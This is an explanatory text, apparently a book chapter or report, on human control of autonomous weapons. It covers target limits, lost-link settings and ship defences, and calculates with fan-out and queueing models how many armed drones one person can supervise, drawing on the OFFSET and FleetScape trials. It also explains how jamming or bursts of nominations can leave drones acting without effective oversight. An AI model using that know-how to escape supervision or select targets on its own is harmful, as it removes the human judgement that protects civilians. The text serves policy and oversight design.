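The distinction between vehicles and people reflects what recognition software can do. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds it easier to imagine software that accurately targets enemy ships or planes than software that attacks individual people. Judging whether a particular person is a combatant would be harder still. Horowitz himself favours wider use of autonomy, and he worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09.

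Besides its proposed ban on weapons that target people, the ICRC (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whatever it is doing. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only through its use or circumstances, for example while soldiers are firing from it. Deciding whether that has happened takes the kind of judgement the fifth question is about.

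A unit about to be overrun by enemy infantry may find the second row of the table hard to accept, because its soldiers could die while a person considers each target. But this danger does not make it safer to use a machine that cannot distinguish an attacker from someone running away.

Every non-lethal decision in the table can also cause deaths, often through delay. If a supply robot takes a longer road to avoid mud, the delay matters little when it is carrying rations but could be fatal when it is carrying blood for a surgeon. The robot therefore needs data on its cargo, and its permission to change course should depend on that cargo. Pointing a sensor at the wrong place can also do harm. If software sends the only drone to follow a lorry, the enemy may use a road that nobody is watching.

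Jamming has the least predictable results of these decisions. An operator can switch off a jammer instantly, but a drone it has already jammed may fall on a house or continue towards its last target. The directive exempts jammers used against equipment based on the kind of force and the target, so a commander should still consider who could die as a result.

### Limits a commander can fix in advance

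The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group in Geneva, proposes that states restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. Weapons would also have to allow timely deactivation, or include a way to destroy, disable or neutralise themselves. They would not be allowed to significantly change their own mission settings, including through learning during the mission, without a person's involvement.

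The group adopted a later version of the draft by consensus on 4 September 2026 (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes, including deletions, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The draft is therefore a non-binding guide to what negotiators thought a commander could control.

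Limits on area and duration together reduce the number of vehicles the drones encounter, and each encounter is a chance to make a mistake. Forty drones searching a district for two hours will encounter far more vehicles than the same drones searching one road for ten minutes. A boundary also lets the commander study the ground beforehand and leave out the villages. But it helps only if the drones can determine their position accurately, and an enemy who feeds them false satellite signals can move them outside the boundary without their detecting it.

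A limit on target type is only as reliable as the software's ability to recognise targets. An order to attack only "tanks" is narrower than one to attack "armoured vehicles", which could include an armoured ambulance. But even the narrower order does not protect a tractor that the software mistakes for a tank.

A cap on the number of attacks deals with that problem better, because drones running the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake. If all 40 mistake a type of tractor for a tank, they could destroy 40 tractors before anyone noticed. A commander who allows two attacks and then requires a person to look at the results limits the loss to two tractors. However, the pause also gives real tanks time to escape.

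A munition that finds no target also needs a way to end its mission. If it blows itself up, it leaves no live warhead behind, but it may injure someone below. If it disarms itself and lands, the enemy may recover it, and the disarming mechanism may fail. The draft's "and/or" appears to let a state choose a timer that ends the mission instead of a control that lets a person end it. A timer works without a radio link, but if an operator notices an ambulance half an hour before the timer runs out, the timer gives them no way to end the mission early.

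### When the radio link fails

A drone that loses contact can wait and try to reconnect, fly home, or land and disarm itself. It can also continue towards a target someone has already approved, or keep searching and attack whatever matches its orders. Its designers and commander have to choose among these options before launch, because nobody can give it new orders once contact is lost.

What a drone is set to do when it loses its link matters most when the enemy is jamming. If every drone flies home, one jammer can stop the whole attack. If they all keep searching for targets to attack, the enemy can use the same jammer to choose when they become unsupervised, and the operator can no longer stop them.

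In most known cases, the drones kept flying towards a target a person had chosen. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb sent quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the signal. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 had a similar ability. The Kargu-2 attacks in Libya remain the disputed exception.

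The Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure. Its directive does not prescribe one response to a lost link, but under its categories, a semi-autonomous weapon that picks a new target after losing contact is acting as an autonomous one.

A sensible setting therefore depends on how far the attack has progressed. A drone that is still searching should hold fire, try to reconnect for a few minutes and then return. If a person has approved a target and the drone has kept it continuously in view, the drone can continue for a short, fixed time. If it loses sight of the target, even briefly, it should break off, because a vehicle that emerges from behind trees may not be the one that went in. This rule will prevent some strikes that would have succeeded. A commander in an area with no civilians could reasonably loosen it, but should do so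 in the orders rather than rely on a factory default.

### Why ship defences may fire by themselves

The US Navy has used Phalanx, its last-ditch gun against missiles, since 1980. An operator normally controls the gun directly, but switches to automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. Horowitz says crews have used Phalanx safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. He says people exercise judgement at two levels, with a commander authorising the gun's use to protect the ship and an operator deciding when to turn on automatic mode.

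The directive exempts such weapons only if they fire at equipment and the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. By the five questions, this is a strong case for delegation, because the ship could be sunk if the weapon holds fire, and a person has no time to approve each shot.

The setting also makes recognition easier. The missile comes to the gun, so the crew does not have to predict where the weapon will go. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile, so speed and course are strong evidence of an attack even if the sensors cannot make out a shape. The crew can see what else is in the air, has a direct connection to the gun, and can switch it off when the attack ends.

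Drones searching open ground have few of these advantages. They travel to the target, perhaps for hours, over places that nobody has checked that day. A parked tank has no speed or course to identify it, so the software must rely on appearance, which the enemy can disguise. Tractors and buses use the same roads. The operator may be many kilometres away on a link that the enemy is jamming. Above all, people rarely have to decide within seconds whether to attack a tank hiding in a wood, so the main reason for letting Phalanx fire by itself seldom applies.

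The setting matters, not whether the weapon is at sea. A gun that protects a trench from incoming drones has most of Phalanx's advantages, although friendly drones may also be flying overhead.

One of the directive's exemptions is broader than the ship example justifies. It covers supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles, even if the attack is slow and small enough for a person to handle. It could arguably allow a drone escorting the 40 tank hunters to destroy an air-defence lorry on the ground. The lorry is equipment, but it has a crew, and a civilian lorry may be parked beside it.

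### The tanks that scattered

Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds ten enemy tanks in column on an open road. The brigade commander approves an attack on that formation, which counts as a "specific target group" under the directive, and launches a swarm. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have gone to find cover. If one drone detects a tank under some trees four kilometres from the road, may it attack?

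A tank averaging 20 kilometres an hour across country can travel about 6.7 kilometres in 20 minutes. By then it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 140 square kilometres, and other tanks could have entered the same circle, so a tank found there may not be the same one.

If the reconnaissance drone followed this tank all the way from the road to the trees, the tank is one of the ten, and the approval still identifies the right target. But the commander approved a strike on an open road, and the tank may now be next to an occupied house. The law requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and nobody has done that for this spot. The drone should get a new approval unless the original orders covered such a case, for instance by ruling out any attack within a set distance of a building.

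If nobody followed the tank, the drone can tell only that a tank it finds looks like the right type. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so a drone now searching for any tank of that model is selecting its own targets, whatever the commander wrote on the original approval. Just Security suggests that this would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind that approval. If an attack then broke the laws of war, it would be unclear how far the commander was responsible.

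An officer might reasonably object that an enemy tank is a lawful target wherever it goes, and that the commander plainly wanted these tanks stopped. But those points support a different order. The commander could have approved attacks on any enemy tank within a marked area for the next 30 minutes, after checking that area for villages and friendly units. That order would accurately describe what the drones were going to do. It would also require an autonomous weapon, and most such weapons need senior review, so a force has a reason to describe the target as a "formation" instead and hope that it stays together.

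Software at headquarters could make it even less clear who selected a target. Suppose it picks out ten tanks from new satellite images and sends their positions to the swarm. Each drone then flies to a target that neither it nor any person selected. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then still apply if the choice moved from the drone to a server. Without that approach, a commander can get the same result by having an officer confirm the ten new positions, provided the officer has time to look at them.

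### Is authorisation before launch enough?

Horowitz argues that it can be. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz thinks talk of loops wrongly suggests that people continuously oversee today's weapons. Once a pilot fires a radar-guided missile such as the AIM-120, the missile uses its own seeker to find the target. Horowitz imagines a future version that recognises aircraft by sight and that nobody can overrule after launch. A commander would still have authorised the use of force and a pilot would still have chosen to fire, and the main difference would be that the seeker "is now smarter".

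Some governments take a similar position. Turkey told the Geneva group that its text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported that the United States and Russia succeeded in removing from the text a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

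The comparison with missiles is valid within limits. A standard that required control until impact would rule out many weapons that armies have used for decades. A seeker that recognizes objects better could also save lives by rejecting a bus that an older one would have hit. It is an improvement if the target and flight time stay the same.

However, forces also want autonomy so that weapons can search for longer and over wider areas, which leaves the commander knowing less about where a target will be. If a missile arrives one minute after the decision to fire, a tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour is still within about 330 metres of where it was, an area of about a third of a square kilometre. After 20 minutes the area is 400 times larger, because it grows with the square of the time.

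A larger area contains more things to hit by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for tanks. On the original stretch of road, with ten tanks and five other vehicles, it would make a false identification about once in 20 missions. If the ten tanks had spread out among 500 other vehicles, it would correctly identify nine or ten tanks and mistake about five other vehicles for tanks, so roughly a third of its targets would be wrong even though its error rates are the same. Any recognition system that sometimes makes mistakes has this problem.

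Broader target types have the same effect. A commander can picture the result of an attack on one ship, but not of attacks on "military vehicles" across a district. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) therefore treats limits on target type, duration, area and scale as core elements of effective rules. The Geneva draft would also have prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

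Horowitz accepts part of this reply. The "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working without reducing human accountability. Horowitz can picture an uncrewed jet with permission to attack enemy bombers, but expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight because it would meet more varied targets and circumstances. The remaining disagreement is about where to limit autonomy. Horowitz puts most weight on having a person who is accountable for the decision, but a commander can accept full responsibility for an attack and still have very little idea what it will hit.

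Authorisation before launch is enough when the commander can predict fairly precisely what the weapon will encounter, and the prediction will still hold when it arrives. A missile fired at a ship in open sea usually meets this condition. Forty drones hunting tanks around villages for two hours do not, but a commander could bring them closer to it by letting each approval expire after 15 minutes and renewing it only after checking newer information. If each drone had its own search area, the commander would have to handle 160 renewals an hour, or one about every 23 seconds.

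## Calculating how many systems one person can supervise

Suppose the commander who has 160 approvals to renew each hour needs 20 seconds to check the newer information for each one. The renewals would take 53 minutes of every hour, leaving seven minutes for everything else, such as steering a drone around a jammer or deciding whether a shape under some trees is a tank.

Two calculations help estimate how many machines one person can supervise. The first covers the help machines need to keep doing their jobs, such as a new route. The second covers the machines' decisions that need a person's approval. Both calculations are fairly easy, but their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the times used.

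### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can manage at a required level of performance. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below the required level. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on the machine to restore its performance to that level.

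Suppose a search drone flies well enough for 270 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. Each drone then has a cycle of 300 seconds and occupies the operator for 30 of them, or a tenth of the time. Ten drones would occupy the operator completely. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same answer by another route. While one drone flies alone for 270 seconds, the operator has time to help nine others, and the first drone makes ten:

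fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10

Crandall and colleagues present this as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. It could be reached only if the drones needed help exactly 30 seconds apart and the operator never paused.

The result also depends on what performance the commander will accept. If a drone gradually drifts off its search pattern, the operator can leave it alone for longer when the commander allows a drift of 200 metres than when the limit is 50. The looser limit raises fan-out without any improvement in the drone or the operator. Surroundings also affect fan-out, because a drone that needs help at every obstacle will need it more often in a town than over open fields.

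A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, since the robot takes longer to reach the next place where it needs instructions. If the search drones flew at half speed and could therefore go 540 seconds without help, fan-out would rise from 10 to 19, but 19 drones at half speed would search less ground than 10 at full speed.

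### Why interaction time grows with the number of machines

Entering a command is usually the quickest part of helping a drone. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning that plan into commands. The first two get harder as the number of robots grows. They suspect that the time needed to understand each robot's situation is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

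The simple formula therefore overestimates the gain from better autonomy. Suppose that helping a drone takes 20 seconds plus one second for every drone under supervision. With ten drones, that is the same 30 seconds as before. If better software then doubled neglect time to 540 seconds, the simple formula would give a fan-out of 19, but the longer interactions would reduce it to 16.

Neglect time has a similar problem, because it depends partly on the operator's behaviour. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, so its neglect time falls even though the robot is the same. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, attributes the overly optimistic predictions of older models to this mixture of robot capability and human behaviour.

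Crandall and colleagues also give a test for teams of different machines, which requires each machine's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose an operator has three of the search drones and a ground robot carrying a wounded soldier. The robot can go only 60 seconds without help and then needs 40 seconds of it. The four machines would occupy the operator for only 70 percent of the time, but helping the three drones in a row takes 90 seconds, so the robot could be left waiting. The team fails the test unless the operator attends to the robot between drones.

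*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied fan-out to drones that inspect buildings. It used Olsen and Wood's version from *Fan-out*, which divides the average interval between a drone's requests for attention by the average time needed to handle a request. Launching a recharged drone took the pilot about 5 seconds, taking manual control took 38 seconds, and planning a new route took 51 seconds. The average, weighted by how often each task came up, was 24.8 seconds. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, which gave a fan-out of 10.6.

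When six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, their awareness of the drones' status was much worse with 10 than with 5. Xu and colleagues therefore treat 10.6 as an upper bound and 5 to 10 as the practical range. They expect a lower fan-out with real drones because radio delays and poor video would lengthen each interaction.

### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

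A drone that needs help may not get it immediately. The operator may be busy with another drone, or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the search drones waits 20 seconds before every interaction, fan-out is 270 ÷ 50 + 1, or 6.4. The delay reduces the number of drones one operator can supervise from ten to about six.

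Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. Most participants were officers or officer cadets, though none had operated drones in service. Including the waiting lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software the participants used. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

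Drones waited mostly because operators did not realise they were needed, which accounted for 63 percent of the delay in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Some operators forgot to fire at a target, leaving a drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger area. One version of the software recommended ways to spread out busy periods, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each version.

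The revised formula is a rough approximation because it treats all waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That is reasonable when the operator is idle because they have missed a problem. But when a drone is waiting for the operator to finish with another one, the formula counts the same time twice, as waiting and as interaction, and so underestimates how many drones one person can supervise.

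Vehicles also wait longer for attention when their operator is busier. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found this in an experiment with 74 participants, reported in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. A force that measures a 20-second wait with four drones should therefore expect a longer wait with ten.

### The 70 percent ceiling

Utilisation is the share of a supervisor's time spent on required tasks. At the basic fan-out of ten drones, it is 100 percent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once their utilisation passed 70 percent.

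One of those studies was an earlier experiment by Cummings and a colleague, in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those with 16 performed significantly worse on three measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The experiment supported 70 percent as the threshold above which performance can be expected to decline markedly, and the researchers suggested that this threshold might apply to other kinds of supervision.

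The ceiling reduces the limit for the search drones from ten to seven. It also gives about seven for the inspection drones that Xu and colleagues studied, which is in the middle of their practical range. This agreement is encouraging, but the Navy experiment tested only three different numbers of missiles and one kind of job. The ceiling is a sensible starting point for planning, but a person who has to make difficult judgements for hours may need a lower one.

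### Approvals as a queue

Nominated targets form a queue whenever they arrive faster than a person can review them. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long they wait. DiVita, Morris and Osga applied it to air defence in *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, work sponsored by the US Navy's research office.

The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose each drone makes one nomination every 20 minutes on average, and one reviewer takes 20 seconds on average to judge it. Nominations arrive at random. Review times are random too, and follow an exponential distribution, which means many short reviews and a few long ones. If *u* is the reviewer's utilisation as a fraction, then:

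average wait = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) × average review time

With 40 drones, a nomination arrives every 30 seconds on average, so the reviewer is busy two-thirds of the time. The average wait before a review starts is 2 × 20 = 40 seconds. The chance that a nomination waits longer than *t* is *u* × e^(−(1 − *u*) × *t* ÷ average review time). The table applies both formulas to different numbers of drones.

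| Drones | Time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Chance of waiting over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 10 seconds | 5% |
| 40 | 67% | 40 seconds | 25% |
| 48 | 80% | 80 seconds | 44% |
| 54 | 90% | 3 minutes | 67% |
| 57 | 95% | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 82% |
| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Going from 40 drones to 54 adds about a third to the reviewer's work but makes the average wait four and a half times as long. This happens because the reviewer needs spare time to clear the backlog after several nominations arrive close together. With 40 drones, the reviewer has an average of ten spare seconds per nomination, but with 54 it is about two. With 60 there is no spare time, so the reviewer cannot catch up after falling behind.

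Even a few long reviews can make the average wait much longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that multiplies the average wait by a factor for how much review times vary. The factor is 1 in the example above. Suppose instead that 95 percent of reviews took 10 seconds and the rest took 210, perhaps because the reviewer had to ask whether friendly troops were nearby. The average review would still take 20 seconds, but the average wait with 40 drones would rise from 40 seconds to nearly two minutes.

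Whether a wait is acceptable depends on what happens in the meantime. A tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 220 metres in 40 seconds and a kilometre in three minutes, and may by then be beside a house. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the average wait with how long an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the organisation has to add staff, send them fewer decisions, or block the action. The framework requires the system to refuse an action when nobody can review it in time. An attack cannot be undone, so the equivalent rule is that the drone holds fire until a person approves.

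### Adding a second reviewer

If a second person shares the queue from 54 drones, the average wait falls from three minutes to about five seconds. The chance of waiting more than a minute falls from 67 percent to 1 percent. Each reviewer is busy only 45 percent of the time, and a long review no longer holds up every nomination behind it.

Much of this gain comes from sharing one queue. If each reviewer took nominations from only 27 of the drones, the average wait would be about 16 seconds, because one reviewer could have a backlog while the other had nothing to do. However, sharing requires both reviewers to know enough about the whole area to judge a nomination from any drone, and neither can assume that the other has dealt with a problem. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci ask whether a team achieves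 as much as its members would separately. The queue formula is based on the assumption that it does.

If two people must both approve every attack, each still has to look at every nomination. Adding the second reviewer may catch more mistakes, but it does not shorten the queue.

Larger teams also need spare time. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) applies Erlang C, the standard formula for several people sharing a queue, to doctors who see patients online. In teams of 6, 10 or 15 doctors, the chance of a delay rises steeply once the doctors are busy more than about 80 percent of the time.

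A reviewer can also shorten the queue by looking less carefully. If the one reviewer for 54 drones spent 10 seconds on each nomination instead of 20, the average wait would fall from three minutes to about eight seconds, nearly as short as with a second reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that reviewers under pressure have reason to rush, since every extra second on one item delays all the others. A force that monitors only waiting times could mistake careless reviewing for efficiency.

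### Flying more drones can leave more to judge

Better autonomy usually lets one person fly more drones because each needs help less often, but it does not necessarily let that person judge more targets. A drone that spends less time waiting for a new route searches more ground and may find more possible targets, and the person reviewing them still has to check what is near each one.

Suppose new software lets the search drones fly for 49.5 minutes without help, up from 4.5, while each interaction still takes 30 seconds. The drones cover more ground, so each makes a nomination every 10 minutes instead of every 20. The table shows how many drones would keep one person busy 70 percent of the time.

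| The person's job | Original drones | Drones with better autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Helping them fly | 7 | 70 |
| Judging nominations | 42 | 21 |
| Both | 6 | 16 |

The software lets one person keep ten times as many drones flying, but halves the number whose nominations that person can judge. As a result, someone who does both jobs can supervise only ten more drones than before. A company could truthfully advertise that one operator can fly 70 drones, but if a force also required that operator to approve every attack, the drones would produce more than three times as many nominations as one person could review.

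Software can reduce the reviewer's work by making fewer false nominations. If it learned to reject tractors, for example, the reviewer would have fewer vehicles to check. A clearer picture of the surroundings could also shorten each review. A longer neglect time is weak evidence that autonomy will help the reviewer, because that depends on what the autonomy improves.

Research on unmanned aircraft supports separating the two jobs, although it did not measure approval of attacks. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concludes that one experienced operator can monitor the health and status of up to 15 aircraft but manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. Decision aids improved operators' performance but did not raise the number of aircraft they could usually manage.

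Watching also takes effort. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports that estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12, largely because most studies mixed watching with intervening. In its own experiment, 24 people only watched between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburb. Coventry University reports that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the person. That is well below many fan-out estimates, even though the participants did not have to intervene.

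### What the formulas leave out

The queue example assumes that nominations arrive independently, but in an attack they often will not. If ten drones reach a tank column together and all nominate targets at once, the last nomination waits three minutes, even if the reviewer was idle beforehand. An enemy can cause the same problem deliberately by attacking from several directions or putting out a group of decoys. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would need between 8.5 and 31 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task, but likewise warns that these averages put no limit on how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they can wait.

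The formulas also count a review as finished whether or not the reviewer was right. A wrong approval may kill someone without lengthening the queue. If the reviewer wrongly refuses a target, the drone can nominate the same tank again, which may add work. If a fifth of the nominations from 40 drones had to be reviewed twice, the workload would be the same as from 48 drones, and the average wait would double to 80 seconds.

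Supervisors also need time to regain situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A reviewer who has been studying a village may need several seconds to make sense of a video from a wood ten kilometres away. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, treats this time as a separate quantity in calculating how many vehicles one person can control. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure it separately because their software recorded when people selected a drone but not when they understood its situation.

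Small errors in measuring this time can greatly change the result. If a trial of the 40 drones left out the 10 seconds the reviewer needed to understand the scene, the true review time would be 30 seconds instead of the measured 20. The reviewer would be busy 100 percent of the time instead of 67 percent, and the queue would grow without limit.

No formula gives a number of systems that one person can supervise in every situation. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to set a universal manageable swarm size, and report that sudden large increases in swarm size made people less accurate. Even a successful demonstration needs a measure of the operator's workload. One person supervised 100 robots in trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but *GURU* (2026) notes that the person's workload repeatedly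 crossed the threshold for overload.

### Setting a ratio for a mission

A unit can use these calculations to choose a ratio to test, provided it uses times from its own equipment and people.

1. List every task that needs the operator, including radio calls and reports. For each approval, specify what the operator must check, such as the target, its surroundings and the position of friendly troops.
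2. Measure how long trained operators take to do each task properly. Start the clock when the alert appears, so that the result includes the time to notice it and understand the scene. Include tired operators and poor video, and record the longest times as well as the average.
3. Estimate how often each task will come up in the busiest part of the mission. An average over two hours is misleading if most of the nominations come in ten minutes.
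4. Add up the time that each machine needs, and find the number that keeps the operator at or below 70 percent utilisation.
5. Set a deadline for each kind of decision and the share that may miss it, then calculate the waits. In the queue example, the 70 percent ceiling allows 42 drones. But if no more than 5 percent of nominations may wait over a minute, one reviewer can handle only 21. Two reviewers sharing a queue could handle 74, more than three times as many.
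6. Work out what happens if several machines need attention together. If ten nominations at once would take too long, use fewer drones, stagger their arrival or bring in another reviewer for that part of the mission.
7. Decide what each machine does when nobody is free. An armed drone should hold fire, while a surveillance drone can carry on searching.
8. Test the ratio in an exercise with decoys, jamming and civilian vehicles, and count wrong decisions as well as late ones. Start below the calculated number and increase it gradually.
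9. Repeat the calculation whenever the software, the terrain or the enemy's tactics change. An update that lets drones fly longer without help may also double the number of targets they nominate.

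## What trials with one operator and many machines have found

The search drones in the previous section had a fan-out of ten. In November 2021, at the US Army base of Fort Campbell, one person sent out 103 different drones and ground robots, some of them simulated, in a two-hour shift. Most of the difference arises because the commander at Fort Campbell gave orders to groups, while the fan-out formula assumes an operator who helps one machine at a time.

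The shift was part of the last field exercise of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with "Yes!" Their results support that answer for sending robots out and keeping them working, but they provide much less evidence about whether one person can judge what the robots find.

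### The OFFSET exercises

DARPA held six exercises, most of them at army training sites built to resemble towns. The robots had to search the buildings for information, use it to locate a "high-value target", and then secure that target. Printed tags, similar to large barcodes, represented everything in the scenario, including civilians, enemy fighters and bombs. An enemy tag could disable a robot over Bluetooth, and the robot then had to stop its mission until a "medic" revived it. Robots could disable some targets only if several reached them together.

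Adams and her co-authors belonged to one of the two teams that built complete swarms. Their robots were small commercial models costing $750 to $3,900 each. On the main days at Fort Campbell, a shift had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way as the real ones.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. The headset showed a miniature model of the town, with icons for the robots and for the tags they had found. It showed no live video. In earlier exercises, the team had found video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the robots often lost contact.

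Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments, according to Oregon State University. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases and tested it in simulation. Each phase contained "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander started a phase with one action, and each robot then planned its own route. The commander could add a task by pointing at a building and choosing a tactic, and software would pick suitable robots nearby. Without orders from the commander, drones with low batteries swapped places with fresh ones, and disabled drones flew home.

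On one day, a plan with eight tactics was enough to task 91 real vehicles, or about 11 per tactic. At that ratio, an operator who can manage ten separate jobs could direct about 110 vehicles, as long as the vehicles rarely need individual help.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

Two commanders took turns. A chest strap recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter recorded the noise around them. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the commander also rated several kinds of workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

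Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (3.1 percent) reached the overload threshold, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts and came in bursts, the longest of which lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

Overload was worst on 16 November, when senior visitors came to watch. During their 35-minute visit, 16 percent of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with less than 5 percent afterwards. The team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible, so when drones and ground robots blocked each other near the launch area, the commander stepped in early instead of waiting for them to reroute themselves.

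The number of vehicles does not explain the other peaks. The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get 30 simulated vehicles to respond. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. The highest share of overload in any shift, 9.5 percent, came on a rainy day when the team worked in a hotel conference room with only 26 simulated vehicles.

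The commander in the hotel also gave the lowest average workload ratings of the exercise. Either the commander did not feel the strain or the sensors were picking up something else, and there are reasons to doubt the sensors. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift. Adams and colleagues also think stress raised the estimates of physical workload, because it affects heart rate and breathing. The figure of 3.1 percent is therefore only approximate.

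The commanders' own accounts are better evidence of what made the work hard. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles because it did not distinguish real drones from simulated ones. The commander had to pick simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could injure the crew outside. At another point, when position reports were running at least half a minute late, the commander said, "We were flying blind." Both commanders also found it tiring to switch between the headset and conversations with colleagues. Starting a prepared plan took little effort, although one commander found it a very anxious moment.

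### A benchmark from 2021

OFFSET is still a useful benchmark because it used real robots in bad weather on an unreliable network. But both commanders had helped develop the system and spent three to eight hours a week using it. An ordinary soldier might do much worse after a short course.

The commanders also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, revived disabled drones and ran the software that passed on orders. The largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles at the launch area and 50 simulated ones, had two commanders, who divided the town between them. So "one person and 100 robots" includes only the person giving orders, and a force that used the ratio to plan its staffing would need to add everyone else.

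The developers of another OFFSET system set out to test one operator with more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). More recent experiments, mostly in simulators, have been narrower in scope. They examine how an operator moves between the whole fleet and one machine, how alerts should work, and what happens when the number of machines changes. The results help show which controls an operator needs.

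### Getting to a single machine

An operator can command machines as a group until one of them has to be handled differently. At Fort Campbell, the commanders had trouble moving ground robots into the exact position needed to disable a target. An operator with armed drones would have a similar problem if seven drones in a group were searching normally and the eighth was heading for a school.

FleetScape, a building-inspection system developed by Xu and colleagues, lets a pilot switch between overseeing the whole fleet and controlling a single drone. Through a mixed-reality headset, the pilot sees a miniature city in the room with the drones flying over it. The pilot can zoom in on one drone and fly it by hand or draw it a new route while the others continue by themselves. An early version jumped straight to the selected drone and followed it, but pilots lost track of the wider mission, so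 the final version zooms in more gradually.

The six pilots each completed three seven-minute missions. They had to inspect five buildings while dealing with problems such as lost satellite positioning and possible collisions. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots, for example, which buildings had drones working on them and why particular drones had stopped. The table gives the average results.

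| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilot (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

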